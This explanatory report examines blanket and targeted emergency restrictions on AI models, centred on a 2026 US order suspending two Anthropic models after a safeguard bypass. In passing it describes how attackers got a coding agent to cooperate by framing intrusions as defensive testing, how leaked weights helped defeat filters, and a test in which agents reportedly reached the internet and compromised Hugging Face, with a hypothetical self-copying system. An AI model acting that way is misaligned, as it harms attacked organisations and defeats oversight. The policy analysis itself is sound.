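# Blanket and Targeted Restrictions on AI Models and Computing Power in Emergencies

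## What an emergency restriction on AI can cover

In an emergency restriction on artificial intelligence, a government or a company cuts off access to an AI model, or to the computers behind it, because the model appears to be causing serious harm or helping someone cause it. Suppose investigators find criminals using a company's online model to break into hospital networks. Officials could have the company withdraw the model from everyone, close the accounts of the attackers or of some larger group they probably belong to, or leave every account open but refuse requests that concern breaking into computers. The choice is difficult because the hospitals' own security staff may be using the same model for much the same tasks, to find weak points before attackers do.

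A blanket restriction, such as withdrawing a model from everyone, cuts off all users or all uses, whether or not they are dangerous. Closing certain accounts or refusing certain requests is a targeted restriction, which applies only to the users, uses, models, sites or training runs that seem to pose the danger.

Officials have all these options only because the model in the example is hosted, meaning it runs on computers operated by its provider or a cloud company, and the operator can stop answering customers' requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download them and run a copy, which nobody can recall. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up a toolkit for pulling back models already in use, but warned that its restrictions are "largely unenforceable"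 on open-source ones. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it completed once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

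Training is the long computation that builds or changes a model, and inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both use compute, which refers to the chips and data centres as well as the amount of calculation they perform.

AI models have safeguards such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, from narrow ones, which unlock some of it in particular circumstances. It concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Officials who hear that someone has jailbroken a model therefore know little about the danger until they learn how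 much the jailbreak unlocks.

An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States tightened these controls on advanced chips bound for China from October 2022 and wrote a rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025. In June 2026, they write, it applied export controls to a hosted model in operation, which legal commentators regarded as the first such use.

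### Five dimensions of breadth

A restriction can be broad or narrow in the users, uses, models or machines, and places it covers, and in how long it lasts.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released one underlying model in two versions, one restricted by user and the other by use. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Giving vetted users a capability that others do not get is called trusted access. Ordinary customers could use the public version, Claude Fable 5, but classifiers diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

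*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which states would ban all training above a set amount of compute and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Inference on existing systems would stay legal, so the ban would do nothing about the attackers in the hospital example.

The American Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule issued in January 2025, set restrictions by country. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access, blocked nearly all access for countries under arms embargo, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. In an emergency, the relevant place may be much smaller than a country, even a single building full of servers.

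The duration of emergency restrictions gets less attention than it deserves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contrasts circuit breakers with measures that authorities keep in force until they have verified that the danger is over. Circuit breakers trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts in stock trading during a steep fall. A law can also make an emergency order expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Perez gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable.

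An order can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered just two models and, on paper, only foreign nationals, but it applied to every use those people might make of the models anywhere in the world, and Anthropic complied by cutting off all its customers. In practice, an order can be limited to foreigners, criminals or malicious requests only if the provider can identify them quickly enough.

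### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Which dimension of a restriction should be narrow depends on what has gone wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) considers two routes to an AI catastrophe, in which either people use a model to do something terrible, such as building weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system evades its creators' control. Theft of a model needs separate treatment because the defences against it are different. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between measures that stop bad actors from reaching dangerous capabilities through the interface the developer intended them to use and measures that stop them from stealing the system.

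In a misuse emergency, a restriction has to stop the model from helping the people who are abusing it. The best-documented case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent (a model with access to tools, so that it can act as well as answer) and used it to target roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from finding vulnerabilities to sorting the stolen data. The provider of a hosted model can close such operators' accounts once it has identified them. Filtering by use is harder, because an honest security tester and an attacker may type nearly the same request. In this case, the operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

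A restriction aimed at theft has to prevent the copying of a model's weights or, if that fails, the running of the copy. Before a theft, the useful measures are security measures, such as limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority. After a theft, most of the measures that work against misuse are useless. Closing customer accounts does not stop a thief who does not need one, and the classifiers on the company's servers cannot screen a copy that runs elsewhere. For the thief, a hosted model has become an open-weight one. The remaining options are to deny the thief the computing power to run the model or to repair the systems that the thief is likely to attack.

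The theft of one model can also undermine targeted restrictions on another. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and people use the leaked copy to devise inputs that defeat a second company's filters. The second company's model then starts giving out dangerous biological information. The second company considers keeping service for customers it has already vetted, but withdraws the model from everyone because attackers might use the leaked model to hack into those customers' accounts. This reasoning is sound, since an allowlist doesn't keep attackers out if they can impersonate the people on it.

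Loss of control is the hardest of these emergencies to define. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials could easily agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it counts.

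An incident in July 2026 is one such uncertain case. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, so on the stricter definition this was probably not a loss of control. Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing models as "going rogue". In their view, the models followed their instructions, and people failed to enforce any boundary.

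That dispute matters more for assigning blame than for choosing a restriction. On either reading, the agents were working in the company's own test, not for customers, so even a total ban on public access would not have stopped them. Stopping them required halting the running programs. Perez points out that a model by itself only produces output; when it "sends" an email, an ordinary program with access to the email account does the sending. Operators can therefore stop the action by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces next.

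This remedy has limited reach because an agent's activity may be spread over several services, and halting it at one can leave the rest running. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices. Duration also matters in a way that it does not when the culprit is a customer whose account can be closed. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the original danger, and imagines a system that has hidden copies of itself on consumer devices and restarts once the restrictions ease. Nobody has documented such a case, but the possibility is a reason not to lift restrictions as quickly as a stock-market halt when a system may be working against its operators.

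### When a restriction backfires

A restriction backfires when it leaves total harm higher than a narrower measure, or no measure at all, would have. Total harm includes the harm the AI system still does despite the restriction and the harm the restriction itself causes. People often say that a ban "backfired" when they mean that it was expensive, which is a different complaint.

Suppose an AI model would do 100 units of harm if nobody intervened, and withdrawing it from everyone would prevent all of that harm but cause 60 units of other harm. Withdrawal would be better than doing nothing. But if a filter on dangerous requests would let through 10 units of harm and cause another 10, for a total of 20, withdrawal would backfire compared with the filter. If attackers could easily get around the filter, so that it let through 70 units instead, the total would be 80 and withdrawal would be the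 right choice. The harm a blanket restriction causes is therefore not enough to show whether it backfired. That also depends on how much harm the alternative would have let through, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

A restriction on AI causes harm of its own when it blocks harmless or protective uses. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database software that only attackers had known about, early enough for it to be fixed before they could exploit it. Switching off such a tool would leave flaws like this one in place. O'Brien and colleagues add that a full shutdown is more likely than a targeted limit to break products that other firms have built on a model, which could lead to deaths in some industries.

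How an AI system is stopped can also cause damage. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, so a sudden halt can cause the release the operators feared. An AI agent stopped partway through its work leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to resolve each one.

Both broad and targeted measures can backfire. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) say a rule backfires when it leaves a technology less safe than no rule would have. In their mathematical model, the rule that backfires is a weak one aimed at only one party. A developer builds a general model to safety level β₀, and a specialist firm then adapts it for a particular trade and raises the level to β₁. Revenue is r times the final safety level, and the developer receives a share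 δ of it. In the simplest version, the developer's payoff is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)², where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each.

Suppose r is 4, the split is equal and both cost figures are 1 (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the paper). Each party then earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of what it adds. With no regulation, each adds 1 unit, final safety is 2, and the developer clears 4 − 1 = 3. If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a level of at least 1.8, the developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 1.8, and clear 3.6. The specialist spends 3.24 to earn 3.6 and stays in business. The rule was meant to raise final safety but has lowered it from 2 to 1.8.

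Laufer and colleagues find that this backfiring effect holds across a wide range of settings, but that it can be avoided with suitable standards for both the model's developer and the firms that build on the model. Their analysis covers standing rules and profit-seeking firms, with no attacker or emergency, so it cannot show how often a targeted emergency order would backfire. But the same incentive could arise in an emergency. If officials ordered only the firms that build products on a model to screen out attackers, the developer would have less reason to screen for them itself.

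## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The episode is the closest thing yet to a real test of a blanket restriction on a hosted model. Most public information about it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, or from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

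### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were poor before the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials also distrusted the way Anthropic shared its strongest models. Under Project Glasswing, its trusted-access programme, Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to get a Mythos model. The administration approved the list, but Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations.

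Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Still, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

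The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's.

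Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has the most useful chronology of Friday's events. A source at Anthropic told the outlet that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

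According to the Axios chronology, the 90-minute deadline applied to a demand made by telephone and expired almost three hours before the letter came. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed about four and a half hours to carry it out. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, wrongly states that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter.

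Officials say they used export controls only after persuasion failed. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, describes three calls involving about six senior officials and says that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks says the administration issued the order reluctantly and denies any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

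Anthropic's side complains that there was no warning before that day, though it does not deny that there were calls. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that nobody had objected.

The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests, since there could have been both hours of pleading and a lack of notice on the same Friday. The two sides still dispute what Anthropic refused to do. Sacks says it refused to fix a flaw, but Anthropic and the government spent part of the next two weeks producing the fix, so a proper repair by Friday afternoon was probably impossible. The realistic request was to withdraw the model while engineers worked on it, and Anthropic refused because it thought the flaw was trivial.

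### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which his department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), based on a copy obtained by Bloomberg, reports that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

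Under the "deemed export" rule in US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian on a temporary work visa in Seattle as well as a user in Shanghai, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

To obey the letter and keep its American customers, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind every request. It said it had no reliable way to verify this in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States and cut off Americans abroad.

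Business customers made it even harder to screen users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many requests reach a model through another company's software. A sales platform or coding tool sends the request automatically, and the employee or contractor using it may be a foreign national. Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their own staff, which no company could arrange in an evening. Anthropic risked prosecution if it gave a foreign national access but faced no legal penalty for blocking Americans, so its safest course was to block everyone.

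The same problem applied to Mythos 5, even though only a small group of known organisations had it, because those organisations also employ foreigners. When Lutnick later allowed some of them to use the model again, he had to explicitly exempt their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Under the original wording, even a fully vetted American company would have had to sort its staff by nationality before using the model.

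Anthropic's other models stayed available because the letter named only these two. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not by itself explain why the letter also named Mythos 5, whose users were already allowed to do what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Fear of the model underlying both versions would explain it.

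Restricting access by nationality was a strange way to address a problem with safeguards, since a bypass works equally well for an American criminal. It makes more sense as a response to the earlier quarrel over which foreign organisations had Mythos, but even for that purpose the order was very broad. According to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out voluntarily, so the people the order newly excluded were mostly citizens of friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. Americans also lost access, although the order did not target them.

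Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick restricted foreign nationals of every country under a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that scope unprecedented.

It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model involves an export, since a user sends text and gets text back without receiving the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department's export bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The government's best reply is that access lets foreigners extract some of the technology through distillation, in which someone collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains a second model on them. Harvard Law Review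 finds this unpersuasive because the same regulations do not treat the release of finished software as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, and judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

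### The dispute over what the bypass exposed

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got something out of Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagree about how much. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the administration believed users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails and effectively reach the more powerful cyber capabilities of Mythos. If so, Anthropic had given the public a hacking tool that it considered too dangerous for general release.

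Anthropic maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous. In its view, the requests that Amazon's researchers got through all fell within this safety margin.

Anthropic supported the claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and it lists eight, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these models was subject to the order.

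Anthropic, an interested party, designed and ran the comparison. Its announcement gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, which matter because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It is good evidence that those results were unexceptional. But officials were worried that the same method would also work on harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, and the comparison cannot rule that out.

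There is less outside evidence. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic had shown it to her.

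The most valuable check would be a verdict from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government and belongs to the department that issued the order. CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards, and Anthropic says that the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, in an announcement written to reassure customers. Even if the summary is accurate, it concerns the safeguards' general strength, which doesn't rule out that they had one serious hole.

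The NSA's reported review supports the opposite conclusion, but the government has published none of its reasoning. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) notes that officials never publicly disclosed a specific threat. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

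On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right in its narrower claim that anyone with an ordinary commercial model could have obtained the results in Amazon's report. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that at a demonstration that week he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for payment. If criminals could do the same with the models left online, withdrawing Fable 5 denied them little.

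Officials did not have this evidence on Friday afternoon, and they could reasonably fear that a method that had worked once would work more widely. The case for keeping the order in force is weaker. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already found the same flaws using other public models, so a first comparison took only hours. Its engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and CAISI's researchers took part in the meetings that followed. Yet the order stood for another two weeks. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no company can currently build.

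### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure indicates the model's potential reach but overstates the disruption. The model was three days old, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

Switching to another model was sometimes difficult. Some companies had set their software to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically, so a tool could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and stopped working on Friday without anyone at the company having chosen to use that model. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every way their systems might send requests to the suspended models. Clients also had to check that their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed a replacement before sending work to it.

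Cyber defenders had more to lose, because they had joined the programme mainly to use Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that many companies with access had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that defenders have limited time to repair their systems before attackers learn to make full use of such models, and that the suspension used up some of that time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber defences also suffered.

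On Sunday, 14 June, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The letter is strong evidence that people who run security teams valued the models, but weaker evidence about the risk. The signatories wrote two days after the order, and many probably knew no more about Amazon's findings than Anthropic had published.

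These accounts describe harm, but neither Bloomberg Government nor Anthropic counts the flaws that went unrepaired or estimates the lost revenue. At a rough guess, a two- or three-week interruption does much less harm than a permanent ban would, since most of the flaws that Mythos 5 would have found in June were still there to find in July. The exceptions are any that attackers discovered in between, and nobody has identified one.

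Some of the disruption continued after the order ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This slightly inconveniences every programmer who uses Fable 5, and the people who planned the shutdown could not have foreseen it.

Bloomberg Government also spoke to an anonymous legal expert who feared that AI companies would stop cooperating with government testers if a disputed finding could lead to a shutdown. The worry is sensible, given that the dispute began with a security report. In the short term, though, Anthropic came out of the dispute promising the government more access to its unreleased models. It may not have done so willingly, since one person familiar with the order told Axios that no company would now want to cross the White House.

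### How the order was lifted

The first talks in Washington had failed by Tuesday, 16 June, leaving the controls in place. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about its use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed himself in a second letter, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained in force. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time. Fable 5 was a product for the general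 public, so officials had to be satisfied with its safeguards.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, quoting a Reuters report, says that under the terms Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

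The technical part of the settlement was much narrower than the order. By Anthropic's own measurement, its new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. This restricts how customers can use the model, but all of them kept access to it.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for their research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker would need to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The June dispute was almost entirely about the first two criteria. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's method would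 score low on both, but officials evidently thought it would score high. A shared scale would not have settled who was right, but it would have made clear what to test.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, not 18 June as some web pages state. On 18 June a deal was only being discussed, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June still left Fable 5 restricted. Anthropic's relaunch announcement offers the model "to users globally" and mentions no nationality checks, although some claim that Anthropic introduced them at the relaunch. With the licence requirement gone, Anthropic no longer had a legal reason to ask users their nationality.

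Counts of the shutdown's length differ because they use different end dates. Spencer Fane counts 18 days, from the order on 12 June to its withdrawal on 30 June. The Atlantic Council counts 19, to the day Fable 5 became available again. For the American organisations on Lutnick's list, the legal restriction on Mythos 5 lasted 14 days.

Other Mythos 5 users were without access for longer than any of these figures. Atlantic Council says that the settlement limited the model to approved US organisations, but the letter quoted by Reuters removed the licence requirement for both models. Most likely, the legal restriction ended and an informal one replaced it. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its remaining partners, at home and abroad.

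### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House took a different approach to GPT-5.6, asking OpenAI to limit its release to a small number of partners that the government had approved. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it announced a first release to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards wider availability, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

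OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. The delay was about as long as the one Anthropic's approved American partners had faced with Mythos 5, but it did less damage. No customer had built anything on GPT-5.6, so no product stopped working, and people waiting for the better model kept what they already had. OpenAI also did not have to check anyone's nationality, since it began with a short list of organisations and added to it.

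Critics of the arrangement asked how officials decided which organisations counted as trusted, The AZB reports. A company left off the list could be at a commercial disadvantage to rivals on it. Although the request was voluntary in form, OpenAI received it in the same month that the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, and it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have agreed otherwise.

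Officials could make this choice only because they acted before the launch. They had the same opportunity with Fable 5, if Anthropic's source is right that the company told them its plans several times. They objected three days after the model became public.

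## How access to a hosted model can be cut for some users or uses

Anthropic could not limit the June cut-off to foreigners because it did not know the nationality of the person behind each request. But providers know or can find out other things about a request, which they can use to decide whether to block it. Suppose a security engineer at a hospital uses a coding tool to ask a hosted model for weaknesses in the hospital's appointment software. The provider can check who she is, where she is, what her employer has permission to do and how much she has already used the model. It can also run a classifier on the request, pass it to a weaker model, or withhold the tools the model would need to act on it. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

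### Checking the account

A provider can open an account for someone it knows little about, or require identity documents first. Individuals who join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber safeguards for approved users, must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A provider can close a known account almost at once, but collecting documents from every existing customer would probably take weeks. It would also lock out honest people without the right papers and would not stop criminals who use their real names.

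Behaviour is often a better guide to which accounts to cut off. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. But a company can detect misuse this way only after it has started, and the number of bans doesn't show how many accounts the company missed.

A provider can impose a location check within hours, because it needs only the internet address that arrives with each request. The check shuts out travellers and honest residents in the blocked country, and it misses anyone whose requests pass through a company outside it. A nationality check needs a document that proves citizenship, which even Anthropic's new verification would not reliably supply. An individual can verify with a driving licence, which usually does not prove citizenship, and an organisation's application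 covers the organisation and the person applying, not every employee. So a second order like the one in June would probably still cut off many Americans.

Providers can also sort accounts into permission tiers, which record what each account may do. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approved organisation must attach its permission to a group of people before anyone can use it. An administrator can do this in minutes, but approval takes days or weeks. Tiers block qualified people who have not applied, and they do not stop a malicious employee of an approved firm. Approved users can also lose their permission. Anthropic caps its tier for professional attack testers at 75 users per organisation. If a company using the developer console exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the permission until it is back within the limit.

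A provider can enforce usage limits by counting what each account consumes, without judging anyone's intentions. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could at first use up to half their weekly allowance on it. That limit was presumably meant to ration computing power, but a provider could use the same count to slow down a suspicious account. A tight limit hurts honest heavy users, such as a team scanning a large body of code, and does little to hinder an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

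### Checking the request

A safety classifier screens the request and the answer, and needs no information about the user. A provider can quickly make an existing classifier stricter, but a new kind of misuse may require a new one, and the classifier that ended the Fable 5 dispute took about two weeks. Classifiers also have weaknesses that their makers miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers, some of them after release. A classifier can also block legitimate work, since one that stops an intruder's request will stop the same request from the hospital engineer.

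Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes such mistakes less harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the engineer usually still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios at the launch that some legitimate security work might be diverted this way (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). A provider can start diverting requests as soon as it has a classifier running and a second model that it considers safe enough. Diversion denies an attacker only what the stronger model adds, which on Anthropic's evidence was very little for the flaws in Amazon's report.

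When users ask a model to act, for instance by running a scan, changing a file or sending a message, the operator can remove the model's access to a particular tool while keeping the model available. The operator has to know which tools the model can reach and what each can do. If the customer installed the tool, the customer has to make the change, which may take much longer than a change made by the provider. Removing a tool also interrupts legitimate automated work, and it does not stop people who only want advice they can carry out themselves.

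For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field most needs. Detailed permission systems for agents ranked third in importance. Some authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such recommendations. Still, the ranking suggests that many operators cannot yet remove one permission without affecting others.

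Withdrawing a model requires the least information, only the model's name, and Anthropic did it in an evening. Withdrawal stops everyone who is misusing the model through the provider, but it also blocks all legitimate users.

### What a classifier's error rates mean

A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Its detection rate is the share of harmful requests it blocks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

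Suppose a model receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 blocked requests would be harmful, despite the low error rates, because harmful requests are so rare.

A provider can usually catch more harmful requests by accepting more false alarms. The table compares the middle setting from the example with a more lenient and a stricter one. The rates are invented for illustration, and the counts are averages.

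| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 | 49,995 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle to the strict setting blocks about 44,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. That may be reasonable if a single missed request could help someone black out a city, but it would be absurd if the request could only help someone deface a website.

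These rates apply to single requests, but an attack may take many. If an attacker needs ten harmful answers and the classifier checks each request independently, a 99 per cent detection rate makes it almost impossible to get all ten. If one answer is enough, the attacker can improve their odds by trying repeatedly, so the provider should also watch for accounts with an unusual number of refusals.

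### The safety margin

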